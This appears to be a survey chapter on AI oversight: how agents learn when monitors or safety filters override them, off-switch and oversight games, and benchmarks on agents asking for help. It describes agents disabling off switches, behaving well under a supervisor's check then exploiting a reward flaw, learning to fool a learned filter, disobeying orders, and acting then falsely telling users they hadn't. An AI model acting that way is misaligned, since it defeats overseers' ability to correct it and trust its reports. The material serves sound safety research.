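A machine can also restrict people's options before they choose, which is the masking described earlier applied to a person. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire. The forest was a grid of 100 squares, and at each step the player chose one burning square to put out.

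An AI system scored every burning square from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best. The player could choose only squares that scored within ε of the best one, apart from a little random noise in the scores. If four squares scored 1, 0.94, 0.6 and 0, an ε of 0.1 would let the player choose either of the first two. With ε at 1, the player could choose any burning square, and with ε at 0, the AI system effectively made the choice.

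Players did best with ε at about 0.1, outperforming people playing without restrictions by 29.65% and the AI system playing alone by 2.31%. The measure was essentially the number of squares lost to the fire. If unrestricted players lost 100 squares over several games, the AI system would lose about 72 and the restricted players about 70.

Most of the gain therefore came from the AI system, but leaving people some choice still improved on it. The 2.31% may be slightly too high because the researchers tried dozens of values of ε and picked the one that did best. Several other values also beat the AI system, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. As the researchers acknowledge, the study used one simple game, and the best amount of restriction could be quite different elsewhere.

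Clinicians can dismiss a warning, but players couldn't ignore the restriction. The players also didn't need to judge when to trust the AI system, because it had already removed the options it rated as poor. Removing options protects people from their worst choices, but it also prevents them from choosing the best option if the system wrongly removes it.

### Feeling in control

The sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an outcome. George and colleagues cite earlier research in which this feeling weakened as automation did more of the work. People who don't feel they caused an action are also less likely to accept moral responsibility for its result. One sign of agency is intentional binding, in which people perceive the time between their own action and its effect as shorter than it was.

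George and colleagues relied on drivers' own reports instead. Some drivers said that small steering forces in the direction they wanted felt like cooperation, while strong forces against their intentions felt like losing control. One driver felt less responsible when shared control forced particular movements, and another felt less responsible when traded control left them with nothing to do. In the Silverstone racing experiment, drivers also felt more in control when the corrections were smaller.

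But people can feel in control without responding well. In the motorcyclist experiment, later reactions were correlated with higher ratings of control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that a late reaction requires a larger movement, which may feel more like the driver's own action. Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when there was less conflict in the steering, although it followed a fixed path and couldn't adapt to them. These correlations come from 24 people who answered one question on each topic, but they are a reason to measure what people can prevent as well as how they feel.

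### What to look for in an AI agent

Developers can test whether an agent relies on its monitor the way drivers relied on steering help. They could give the coding agent the same clean-up tasks repeatedly in a test environment, tell it in half the runs that a monitor will block dangerous commands, and count the dangerous commands it proposes, including those that never run. Suppose it proposes deleting `orders*` in 1% of runs when it isn't told about a monitor and 2% when it is. The monitor would then have to block half of these proposals just to bring the risk back down to 1%.

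Developers can also measure shifted errors. After two blocked deletions, the agent might leave `orders_test` in place and report that the job is finished. The number of blocks would fall, which could look like an improvement, but the test data would still be there. Developers should count unfinished clean-ups as well as excessive deletions. They should also record how long justified actions wait, because a delay can harm the user whether the monitor overrides a doctor or a program.

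The human causes of these changes are less likely to carry over to AI agents. Anthropic's classifier didn't get worse during long sessions, although its human testers did. Fatigue is still a problem when a person supervises the agent, because that person, like a driver under traded control, has to watch for long periods and then respond quickly. Embarrassment is even less likely to affect an agent, which has no career to protect and no crowd watching it. A block can still change the agent's later behaviour, through the text it reads during the session or through training.

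## What does an agent learn when its actions are changed during training?

If a monitor changes an agent's action during reinforcement learning, training can credit the reward to either the action the agent proposed or the one that ran. This choice can determine whether the agent learns to manage without the monitor or to depend on it.

### Which action gets the credit

Suppose developers train the coding agent on copies of the company's database. Whenever the agent proposes to delete `orders*`, the monitor deletes only `orders_test` instead. Clearing the test data without losing the real orders earns 10 points. The agent estimates the reward for each command, starting at 0, and usually proposes the command with the highest estimate. After each attempt, the training program moves one estimate halfway towards the reward earned.

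On the first attempt, the agent proposes the broad deletion, the monitor runs the narrow one, and the reward is 10. If the program credits the reward to the command that was executed, the estimate for the narrow deletion rises to 5 and the estimate for the broad one stays at 0. The agent then proposes the narrow deletion itself, so the monitor no longer needs to correct it, and the estimate for it rises to 7.5 and then towards 10.

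If the program credits the proposed command, the estimate for the broad deletion rises to 5 instead. The agent proposes it again, the monitor corrects it again, and the estimate climbs towards 10. The agent may occasionally try the narrow deletion, but that is also worth 10, so the agent has no reason to switch. Both agents do equally well while the monitor is running, but without it the second agent deletes the customers' orders.

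*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem action aliasing. Several proposals lead to the same executed action, so the agent can't learn the difference between them. The paper compares treating the filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the agent's policy, in which case the learning signal passes back through the filter. Aliasing affects both methods. If the filter limits a robot to 1.0 m/s, proposals of 1.2 and 1.6 m/s have the same result, so a small change in the proposal has no effect and doesn't show the agent how to improve. A penalty for being corrected restores the difference. In the database example, a penalty of 2 points would make the broad deletion worth 8 and the narrow one 10.

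What the agent learns also depends on the kind of override. If the monitor vetoed the broad deletion and ran nothing, the reward would be 0, and crediting that reward to the proposal would teach the agent to try something else. The agent doesn't learn this when the monitor finishes the task for it.

If the reward is credited to the executed action instead, the agent never learns that the broad deletion is harmful, because the deletion never runs. If the agent's estimate of the deletion's value had started at 20 instead of 0, nothing would lower it, and the agent would keep proposing the deletion forever.

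### Interruptions that don't affect learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduced the standard definition of an agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it. The paper gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, which earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners care more about the boxes outside.

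Orseau and Armstrong describe the interrupted agent's behaviour as

P(a′ | h) = θ · I(h) · π_INT(a′ | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a′ | h)

Here I(h) is 1 if the history h calls for an interruption and 0 if it doesn't, although values in between are possible. During an interruption the agent follows the policy π_INT, which might be to stop moving. Otherwise it follows its own policy, π. A requested interruption takes effect with probability θ. Learning is safely interruptible if, even as θ approaches 1, π still approaches the policy that would be best without further interruptions.

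θ can't simply be 1 from the start. An agent that always gets interrupted at the same point may never learn what lies beyond it. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient lets the share of failed interruptions fall as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state. After 100 visits, 10% of interruptions would still fail, and after 10,000 visits 1% would. Nobody would accept that from an emergency stop on a real robot, though it might be tolerable in a simulator.

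Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, has this property under the right conditions. After each step, it moves its estimate for the executed action towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, s′. The algorithm uses this maximum even if an interruption then prevents the agent from taking that action. SARSA, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually runs next:

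r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

If an interruption determines a′, its cost enters the estimate, and SARSA learns to avoid states where interruptions happen.

A small example from the paper shows how Q-learning and SARSA differ. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total. It can also move on and earn 1 per step, worth 2 in total, but it then passes through a state where an interruption would reduce its reward to 0. If interruptions happen there at least half the time, moving on is worth at most 1.75. Q-learning still learns to move on, while SARSA learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it.

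A small change to SARSA fixes the problem. When an interruption determines the next action, the update instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. This algorithm, Safe SARSA, learns the same behaviour as Q-learning in the long run.

Deleting interrupted runs from the training data doesn't work, as *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows with a similar example. Suppose a quick script finishes a job half the time, earning 1, and otherwise reaches a dead end that earns 0, where the monitor always interrupts. A slower script always earns 0.7. The quick script is worth 0.5 on average, but if developers delete the interrupted runs, only its successes remain and it appears to be worth 1. The agent then picks the quick script and needs interrupting more often.

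Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real machine could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must learn to resist interruption. They left open whether all learning methods can be made safe in this way, and gave as a doubtful case methods that search directly for a good policy.

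### Agents that ignore the monitor and agents that adapt to it

Langlois and Everitt extended the question from interruptions to any change that a monitor makes, using the modified-action model described at the start. They found that the result depends on what the algorithm optimises:

- Q-learning learns the policy that would be best without a monitor. So does "virtual" SARSA, which uses the same rule as Safe SARSA.
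- Standard SARSA, which they call "empirical", takes account of the monitor's future changes but ignores its effect on the current action. In some problems, it has no stable solution to settle on.
- Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, adapt to the monitor completely.

An agent can adapt by moving to states where the monitor has less influence, for instance by disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that the monitor has less reason to object.

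Langlois and Everitt tested both possibilities in a small simulated problem. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in each case. When the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. One time in ten, the agent gets the opposite of what it chose. The last column shows the average score under these rules.

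| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and completed the task honestly would score 1.8. Evolution strategies beat this score by behaving well in the check and exploiting the flaw in the reward afterwards. Each algorithm ended with the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt say that Q-learning is arguably preferable despite its terrible score, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward.

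Ignoring the monitor has a drawback, which they showed in two other small worlds. In one, the agent could disable its off switch, and in the other it could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made many of its later moves random. Some algorithms left the off switch alone and others avoided the whisky, but none did both. In both worlds, something other than the agent's policy sometimes chooses the action, so an algorithm that ignores the off switch's effect on its actions also ignores the whisky's.

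Developers can avoid this problem by choosing which action to record based on what caused the change. If they record the action the agent intended when it was drunk, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid whisky. Q-learning ignores an interruption if they record the action that was actually executed. This method works only if the change to the action depends on what the agent would do in the current state, not on its policy in other states.

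*Discovering Agents* (2022), a later analysis using causal diagrams, notes that an agent whose decisions may be overridden will generally do worse if it ignores how this happens. The incentive to adapt therefore comes from the problem itself, and Q-learning avoids this incentive only by optimising something slightly different from the reward it will get.

Developers usually train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which make the model more likely to write what it wrote in high-scoring runs. These methods normally reinforce the action the model proposed, even if the monitor replaced it with another. Agents trained this way should therefore adapt to a monitor much as those trained with evolution strategies did, although Langlois and Everitt didn't test policy-gradient methods.

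### Training a drone with its safety filter

Robotics researchers often want an agent to adapt to its filter, because the filter will still be running when the robot is in use. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. The limits on the drone's position were slightly tighter than the figure, so following the path perfectly would have broken them.

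They changed the training in three ways. The filter corrected unsafe actions, each run began from a state that the filter could keep safe, and the agent lost reward whenever the filter corrected it:

reward used in training = task reward − w · ‖a − a′‖²

The penalty grows with the square of the correction, and w sets its weight. The table compares agents trained this way with agents trained without the filter, some of which lost points for breaking the limits.

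| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, w = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, w = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter, w = 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

The clearest benefit is safety during training. The final score of 214 is only 2% higher than that of the best agent trained without the filter, which is a small gain given that scores varied by about 14 points. An agent trained with the filter and a small penalty can hardly fly without it. With a larger penalty (w = 10), the average score is about the same whether or not the filter is on during flight, although scores varied by 50 points with it off. Even these agents broke the limits when they flew unfiltered, so a high score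 doesn't show that the filter is unnecessary.

The filter also let the drone learn in fewer steps. With all three changes, it passed a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than with ordinary training. But each step took five times as long to compute, so reaching that score took about twice the computing time. Needing fewer steps is still worthwhile when steps are hard to collect, as on a physical robot. In a more detailed simulation for the real drone, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step.

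Later work confirms that agents should train with the filter they will use. *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter and an agent together for systems with many variables. When the agent wasn't trained through the filter, it performed worse because it hadn't adapted to the corrections, and it was slightly less safe. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), competing robots train and operate with the same filter, and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

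### Removing the filter

Sometimes a filter is too slow or needs too much information to use outside training. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, give the example of a team of 20 robots whose central filter needs every robot's position and proposed action. The filter takes 16.9 milliseconds to calculate the corrections, a third of the time between control steps.

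An agent trained with such a filter using soft actor-critic, a common algorithm, collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes. One is action aliasing, in which the algorithm overvalues unsafe actions that the agent proposed and the filter corrected. The other is that the filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of escaping one.

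Their method deals with each cause separately. The agent learns only from executed actions, so it never gets credit for an unsafe proposal. The researchers also generate artificial situations in which robots are about to hit something, record the action the filter would choose in each, and train the agent to imitate it. The robots don't have to enter these situations, so training stays free of collisions.

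Tested without a filter, robots trained with the new method had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes when they could sense only their surroundings, which suggests a true rate below about 0.2% in those scenes. With an earlier method that adjusts the reward, robots collided in up to 44% of episodes in one of the same settings. But when robots trained with the new method could see the whole scene, they collided in up to 8.3% of episodes. There is a proven limit on the probability of a collision, but it holds only if the artificial situations adequately cover those the robots later meet.

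### Masking, replacement and projection in a benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three main ways of correcting actions on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in two dimensions. They used five learning algorithms and trained each one ten times per setting. All the agents whose actions were corrected stayed safe, while the others were still breaking the safety rules at the end of training.

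On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. One reason may be that projection puts the executed action at the edge of the safe set. The next safe set is then often small, and a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with very little choice. Random replacement also makes the agent try a wider range of safe actions. The masking method could handle only box-shaped sets of safe actions, so its weaker result is weak evidence against masking in general.

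They also compared different records of a corrected action. Masking doesn't appear in this comparison because a masked agent can propose only safe actions.

| What the training program stores | With replacement | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action and the reward received | Worked well | Much worse than with replacement |
| Proposed action and a reduced reward | Best | Best |
| Executed action and the reward received | Reduced performance | Improved performance |
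| Both of the previous two entries | Reduced performance | Improved performance |

Storing the executed action probably hurt replacement because a random substitute can differ greatly from anything the agent would have chosen. This is a particular problem for "on-policy" algorithms, which assume that the recorded actions came from the agent's current policy. Krasowski and colleagues recommend adding a penalty for corrections where possible, and found that even a constant penalty helped. They also warn that an agent can learn to exploit a badly chosen penalty.

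These averages cover only two simple tasks, so they're weak evidence about which method would suit a complicated robot. Projection changes a good proposed action less than random replacement does, which may matter more when the agent knows the task well.

### When a filter costs nothing

In their 2025 paper on safety filters, Oh and colleagues prove that filtering need not reduce what an agent can achieve, even though it removes options. An agent that trains and operates with a perfect least-restrictive filter can reach the same long-run performance as the best policy that never fails.

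The best filtered policy does exactly as well as the best safe policy. It does at least as well because the filter doesn't change a policy that proposes only safe actions, and it can't do better because every action that comes out of the filter is safe. Similarly, an agent that gets within 1 point of the best possible result in filtered training is within 1 point of the best safe result in use.

The theorem has several conditions:

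- The filter is exactly least-restrictive, with no errors in either direction.
- Training starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe for ever.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter follow the same rules throughout, and rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm would find a near-optimal policy in an ordinary problem of this kind.
- The same filter stays in place after training.

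The last condition is essential. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment, which amounts to crediting the action the agent proposed. An agent that always proposes deleting `orders*` and relies on the monitor to narrow the command would count as optimal.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting anything. One filter simulated what would happen after each proposed action and checked that the car could still stop safely. With this filter, the car had no accidents during training and scored at least as well as unfiltered agents. A faster filter, which used a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some accidents, but fewer than with no filter. The theorem doesn't cover learning speed, which improved clearly only on the circle task.

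An over-cautious filter does worsen the agent's performance, and training can't fix this because the agent can only become as good as the best behaviour the filter allows. Even a perfectly trained robot takes nearly three times as long to approach the wall under the barrier filter described earlier as under the least-restrictive one. Krasowski and colleagues give the extreme example of a car that stays at the roadside for ever because its filter allows nothing else.

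Nobody can work out the full set of safe commands for a coding agent, so its monitor will sometimes be too strict and sometimes too lenient. If the monitor blocks every deletion in training, the agent may learn to leave test data in place and keep doing so after developers make the monitor less strict.

### Interventions as training data

An agent can learn from a correction in two ways. The substituted action is an example of what to do, and the timing of the intervention is evidence that something had already gone wrong.

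Imitation learning uses the first kind of information. An agent that only watches an expert sees the situations the expert gets into, so it may not know what to do after its own mistakes. Interactive imitation learning addresses this problem. Gadipudi and colleagues describe DAgger, a 2011 method that lets the agent act, asks an expert what the right action would have been in the resulting situations, and adds the answers to the training data. Their own method instead queries the filter about artificial situations, because letting an untrained robot act could cause a crash.

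When the monitor narrows the coding agent's deletion, it creates a similar example, which shows that the agent should write `orders_test` in this situation. Developers could also train the agent on the comparison between the broad and narrow commands, so that it learns to prefer the narrow one. This works only if the monitor's correction is right. In the ReplayRCA experiment, one monitor changed a refund to the wrong amount, and an agent trained on that correction would learn the monitor's mistake.

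An agent can learn from when a monitor intervenes, even if the correction itself isn't useful. Developers can give the agent a reward of −1 whenever the monitor intervenes and 0 otherwise, and use a learning algorithm that assigns part of the penalty to the earlier decisions that led to the intervention. With a discount factor of 0.9, an intervention ten steps later counts as −0.35 now. Suppose the monitor corrects a deletion command, but the agent's real mistake was connecting to the production server ten steps earlier. The agent can learn from the penalty to avoid that connection too, which it couldn't learn from an example of the correct deletion command.

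This signal can still be right overall when most blocks are false alarms, as they were in the earlier calculation for Claude Code's classifier. At the same error rates, the average penalty would be 0.83 for a dangerous action and only 0.004 for a harmless one. But if the false alarms were concentrated on one kind of useful action, such as legitimate deletions, the agent would learn to avoid it.

A more serious problem is that the agent can earn the same reward by avoiding detection. Langlois and Everitt mention a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce actions that fooled a learned filter. Penalizing the agent for interventions gives it a stronger incentive to do this. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping a second monitor out of training and using it only to check for what the first one missed.

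### What this means for language-model agents

The agents trained in these experiments were all small programs, not language models. They moved through simple worlds, balanced pendulums, drove simulated cars or flew drones. The most recent results, from autumn 2026, are still about robots. Recent work on language-model agents has mostly used interventions to improve the monitor rather than the agent. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained monitors on what happened after a takeover but left the agents unchanged.

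A block by Claude Code or Codex can change the agent's plan, but it doesn't change the underlying model. The agent loses what it learned when the session ends unless somebody saves it. Training on thousands of such sessions could make the lesson permanent, but it could also teach the agent to get past the monitor. OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat approval as an obstacle. The results for evolution strategies are consistent with that reasoning, but the experiments didn't test it.

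Developers could test this directly and fairly easily by training two copies of a coding agent on the same clean-up tasks, one with a monitor that corrects its commands and one without. They could then give both copies new tasks on disposable databases with no monitor. If the copy trained with the monitor tried to delete `orders*` more often, it would have learned to depend on the monitor. Repeating the test with a penalty for corrections would show whether the remedy that worked for drones also works for language models.

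## Can an agent learn when to ask for oversight?

An agent could ask for a check when it is unsure and act alone the rest of the time. That way, the monitor would not have to review thousands of harmless actions, but the agent would have to ask at the right moments.

### Act, stop or wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that doesn't know how much an action is worth to the person it serves. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets the action go ahead or switches the agent off. Switching the agent off is worth 0 to the person.

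Suppose the coding agent has a clean-up script that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Running it at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent waits for a person who always judges correctly, only good scripts run, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong decision at a rate e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

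This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. Running the script immediately would be a mistake 40% of the time, so the agent should wait only for someone who is wrong less often than that.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the agent never loses by waiting for a person who always decides correctly, and that it gains if the action could turn out either good or bad. The agent has to treat the person's decision as information about the action. If the off switch stopped half of all scripts at random, waiting would be worth only 1. In safe interruptibility, by contrast, the agent learns as if nobody will interrupt it again.

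A poor judge is more dangerous when the stakes are high. If the loss from a bad script were 1,000 instead of 10, the agent shouldn't run it without asking, but waiting would be worth 6 − 406e, which is positive only if the person's error rate, e, is below 1.5%. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of dangerous commands. An agent with a reviewer like that should look for a safer script instead of asking permission to run this one.

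### When the agent's estimate is wrong

Suppose the agent estimates a 95% chance that the script is good, but the true chance is 60%. By its own estimate, running the script is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, where e is the reviewer's error rate, so it waits only if the reviewer errs less than 5% of the time. If the reviewer errs 10% of the time, the agent runs the script at once and gets 2 on average, whereas waiting would have given it 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

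*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a small language model that can pass a task to a stronger one. The small model keeps updating its estimate of its own chance of success, and passes the task on when that has the better expected result. The method depends on that estimate being well calibrated, and it failed in simulations when calibration was poor. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points to three further assumptions in the Off-Switch Game: the game is played once, the person is rational, and asking carries no penalty. Small changes to these assumptions can produce an agent that resists correction.

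Asking can also go wrong when the agent and the person know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example about deleting files. The user's computer has either an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which. The agent's script works on only one of them, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

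| | Script for old system | Script for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks but can't say which script it has, the user should approve only on the new system, and the average result is 1. Even with a perfectly rational user, the agent does best by running old-system scripts without asking and asking only about new-system ones, which raises the average to 1.75.

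If the agent can say which script it has, the user can approve exactly the ones that match, and the average rises to 2. So a request for approval should include what the agent has found out, such as the list of tables that `orders*` matches. But sharing only part of the information can backfire. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the best agent ask less often.

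### Should the agent obey every order?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, considered an agent that can choose whether to follow a person's orders. An agent that always obeys can do no better than its orders, so if the person orders the right action 90% of the time, the agent takes the right action 90% of the time.

An agent that learns from past orders what the user wants could correct some of the other 10%. For example, if the user has always kept last month's records but mistypes a date, the agent could keep them anyway. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible agent does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and better if the user ever makes mistakes. But it achieves this by becoming less obedient, because as it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are right.

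The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of what people might want. Suppose the coding agent's model includes only storage costs and speed, and the user orders it to keep an old log table that auditors need. Keeping the table is not the best choice however much the user cares about cost or speed, so the agent treats the order as a mistake and deletes the table. In simulations, agents whose models lacked a relevant factor disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than obedient agents. Agents whose models included irrelevant factors were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than purely obedient ones.

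Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the agent obeys every order and records how often its own model, given only that order, would have chosen the same action. With the learning method they recommend, a correct model should nearly always agree with the orders. If it often disagrees, the model is probably missing something, and the agent should keep obeying. A coding agent could apply the same test to vetoes. If its model implies that five vetoes in a row were mistakes, the model is more likely to be wrong than the monitor.

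### Asking and checking at the same time

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the problem to a long series of decisions. At each step, a fixed policy proposes an action. The agent then chooses whether to act or ask, and an overseer simultaneously chooses whether to trust or check.

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | Proposed action runs | Proposed action runs |
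| Agent asks | Proposed action runs | Overseer can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

An override is possible only when the agent asks and the overseer checks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model situations where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible.

Their first theorem says that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some state, the overseer doesn't lose. It makes two assumptions. The first is that the game has a "potential", a single shared score that rises or falls by exactly as much as either side's expected result when that side changes its own policy. The second is that the overseer gets no separate benefit from being asked. Then

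overseer's gain = agent's gain + change in the overseer's separate interests

Neither term on the right is negative, so the overseer can't end up worse off. The easiest way to meet both assumptions is to give the agent and the overseer the same reward, but then the theorem is obvious, because anything that helps one helps the other. Making the agent's interests match the overseer's is the hard part.

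A weaker version allows each side's reward to differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step. The overseer's loss is then at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 200 points, four times the penalty for a safety violation in the paper's first experiment.

The second theorem assumes that both sides have the same reward, which consists of a penalty for unsafe actions and smaller penalties for asking and checking. It also assumes that some pair of policies is completely safe. The safe pair with the lowest total penalty for asking and checking is then stable, because neither side can reduce that total alone without making an unsafe action possible.

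The theorem doesn't guarantee that the two sides will learn this pair, because they could also settle on never asking and never checking. Asking an overseer who always trusts carries a penalty and changes nothing, and so does checking an agent that never asks, so neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone.

### Lava and smart locks

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a small grid. They trained a policy to reach a goal, froze it, and put lava in three places along its route. The overseer didn't know where the goal was and corrected the policy by choosing a random move that avoided lava. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and checking.

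During training, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero. The share of steps on which the agent asked and the overseer checked fell from about 50% to 28.2%. When the penalty for checking was ten times the penalty for asking, there were still no violations, but the agent asked on about 40% of steps and the overseer checked on about 32%.

The violations took up to 80,000 practice runs to disappear, which would be acceptable only in a simulator. The overseer also had to know which moves led into lava. A safety filter with the same knowledge could have blocked those moves from the first run, without waiting for the agent to ask.

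The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which assistants use tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 p.m., but doesn't specify which emails count as invitations or when access should end. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into about ten steps, of which two were risky on average. Two separately trained versions of the language model Qwen3-30B played the agent and the overseer, so no people took part.

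The table shows how often each side stepped in, averaged over ten training runs.

| | Start of training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks at risky steps | about 85% | 99.2% |
| Overseer checks at risky steps | about 85% | 99.8% |
| Agent asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Overseer checks at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |

Overman and Bayati give no violation rate for this experiment, but if the two sides chose independently, the share of risky steps that went ahead without a check fell from about 28% to 1%. The agent already asked for oversight on most of the risky steps before training, so the largest change was that it stopped asking on safe ones.

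The task was easier than real work in one important way. At the second risky step in the smart-lock scenario, the description stated that the user had given no end time, and the agent had instructions to ask when a task was underspecified. In real work, an agent has to notice the missing end time itself.

A tired overseer could also undo the training. In this experiment, the agent lost 3 points each time it asked for oversight. The first risky step in the smart-lock scenario had an 80% chance of a 40-point penalty, an average loss of 32 points, so asking raises the agent's expected score only if the overseer prevents the loss more than about 9% of the time. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. At that rate, asking would prevent an average loss of 1.6 points but add a 3-point penalty, so the agent would learn to stop asking.

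### Do current agents notice what they don't know?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice gaps while they work. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated person questions. The table shows the results for software engineering, where a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

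| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

An agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task, so even one that asked about 80% of gaps would resolve all of them in only about 41% of tasks with four independent gaps. Agents did better on database queries, where Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of gaps. When it could read the request but not explore the database, it asked about only 11%, so asking all the questions before starting work wouldn't be enough.

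Training also helped a 32-billion-parameter model ask better questions and solve more tasks. Trinh and colleagues rewarded the model for questions that addressed a real gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones. Training on database tasks improved its questions in software engineering, and vice versa, so it had learned something more general than a list of topics to ask about.

Agents also have to recognise when they shouldn't act. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models held back in 59% of the tasks where they should have. They were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report.

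Many of these agents failed even though they had the information they needed. In tasks where the warning sign appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the cases where an agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user it hadn't.

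Newer models have replaced most of those in both tests and may do better, though greater ability doesn't guarantee it. Across the generations that Liu and colleagues compared, Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

### What asking can replace

Asking works best when only the user has the missing information. If a user might want a test table either emptied or removed, a monitor that looks for dangerous commands would find nothing wrong with either, but the agent can ask which the user wants. Agents already sometimes ask such questions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that on complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask questions more often than people interrupt it.

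Asking can't catch mistakes the agent doesn't notice. An agent that has mistaken a production database for a test database, as in one of the incidents described earlier, has no reason to ask before deleting it. An agent following hostile instructions from a web page may not ask either. Overman and Bayati designed their game for cooperative agents and present it as a complement to monitors that guard against uncooperative ones.

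Suppose an agent is about to take 100 harmful actions and asks about 60 of them, close to the average in the AgentAbstain tests. If the reviewer stops 90% of those, asking prevents 54. A monitor that reviews every action and catches 83%, as Claude Code's classifier did with overeager actions, prevents 83. Using both would prevent about 92 if the agent's misses and the monitor's were independent. They may not be, because most of the classifier's misses came from wrongly assuming the user had consented, and an agent that makes the same mistake won't ask.

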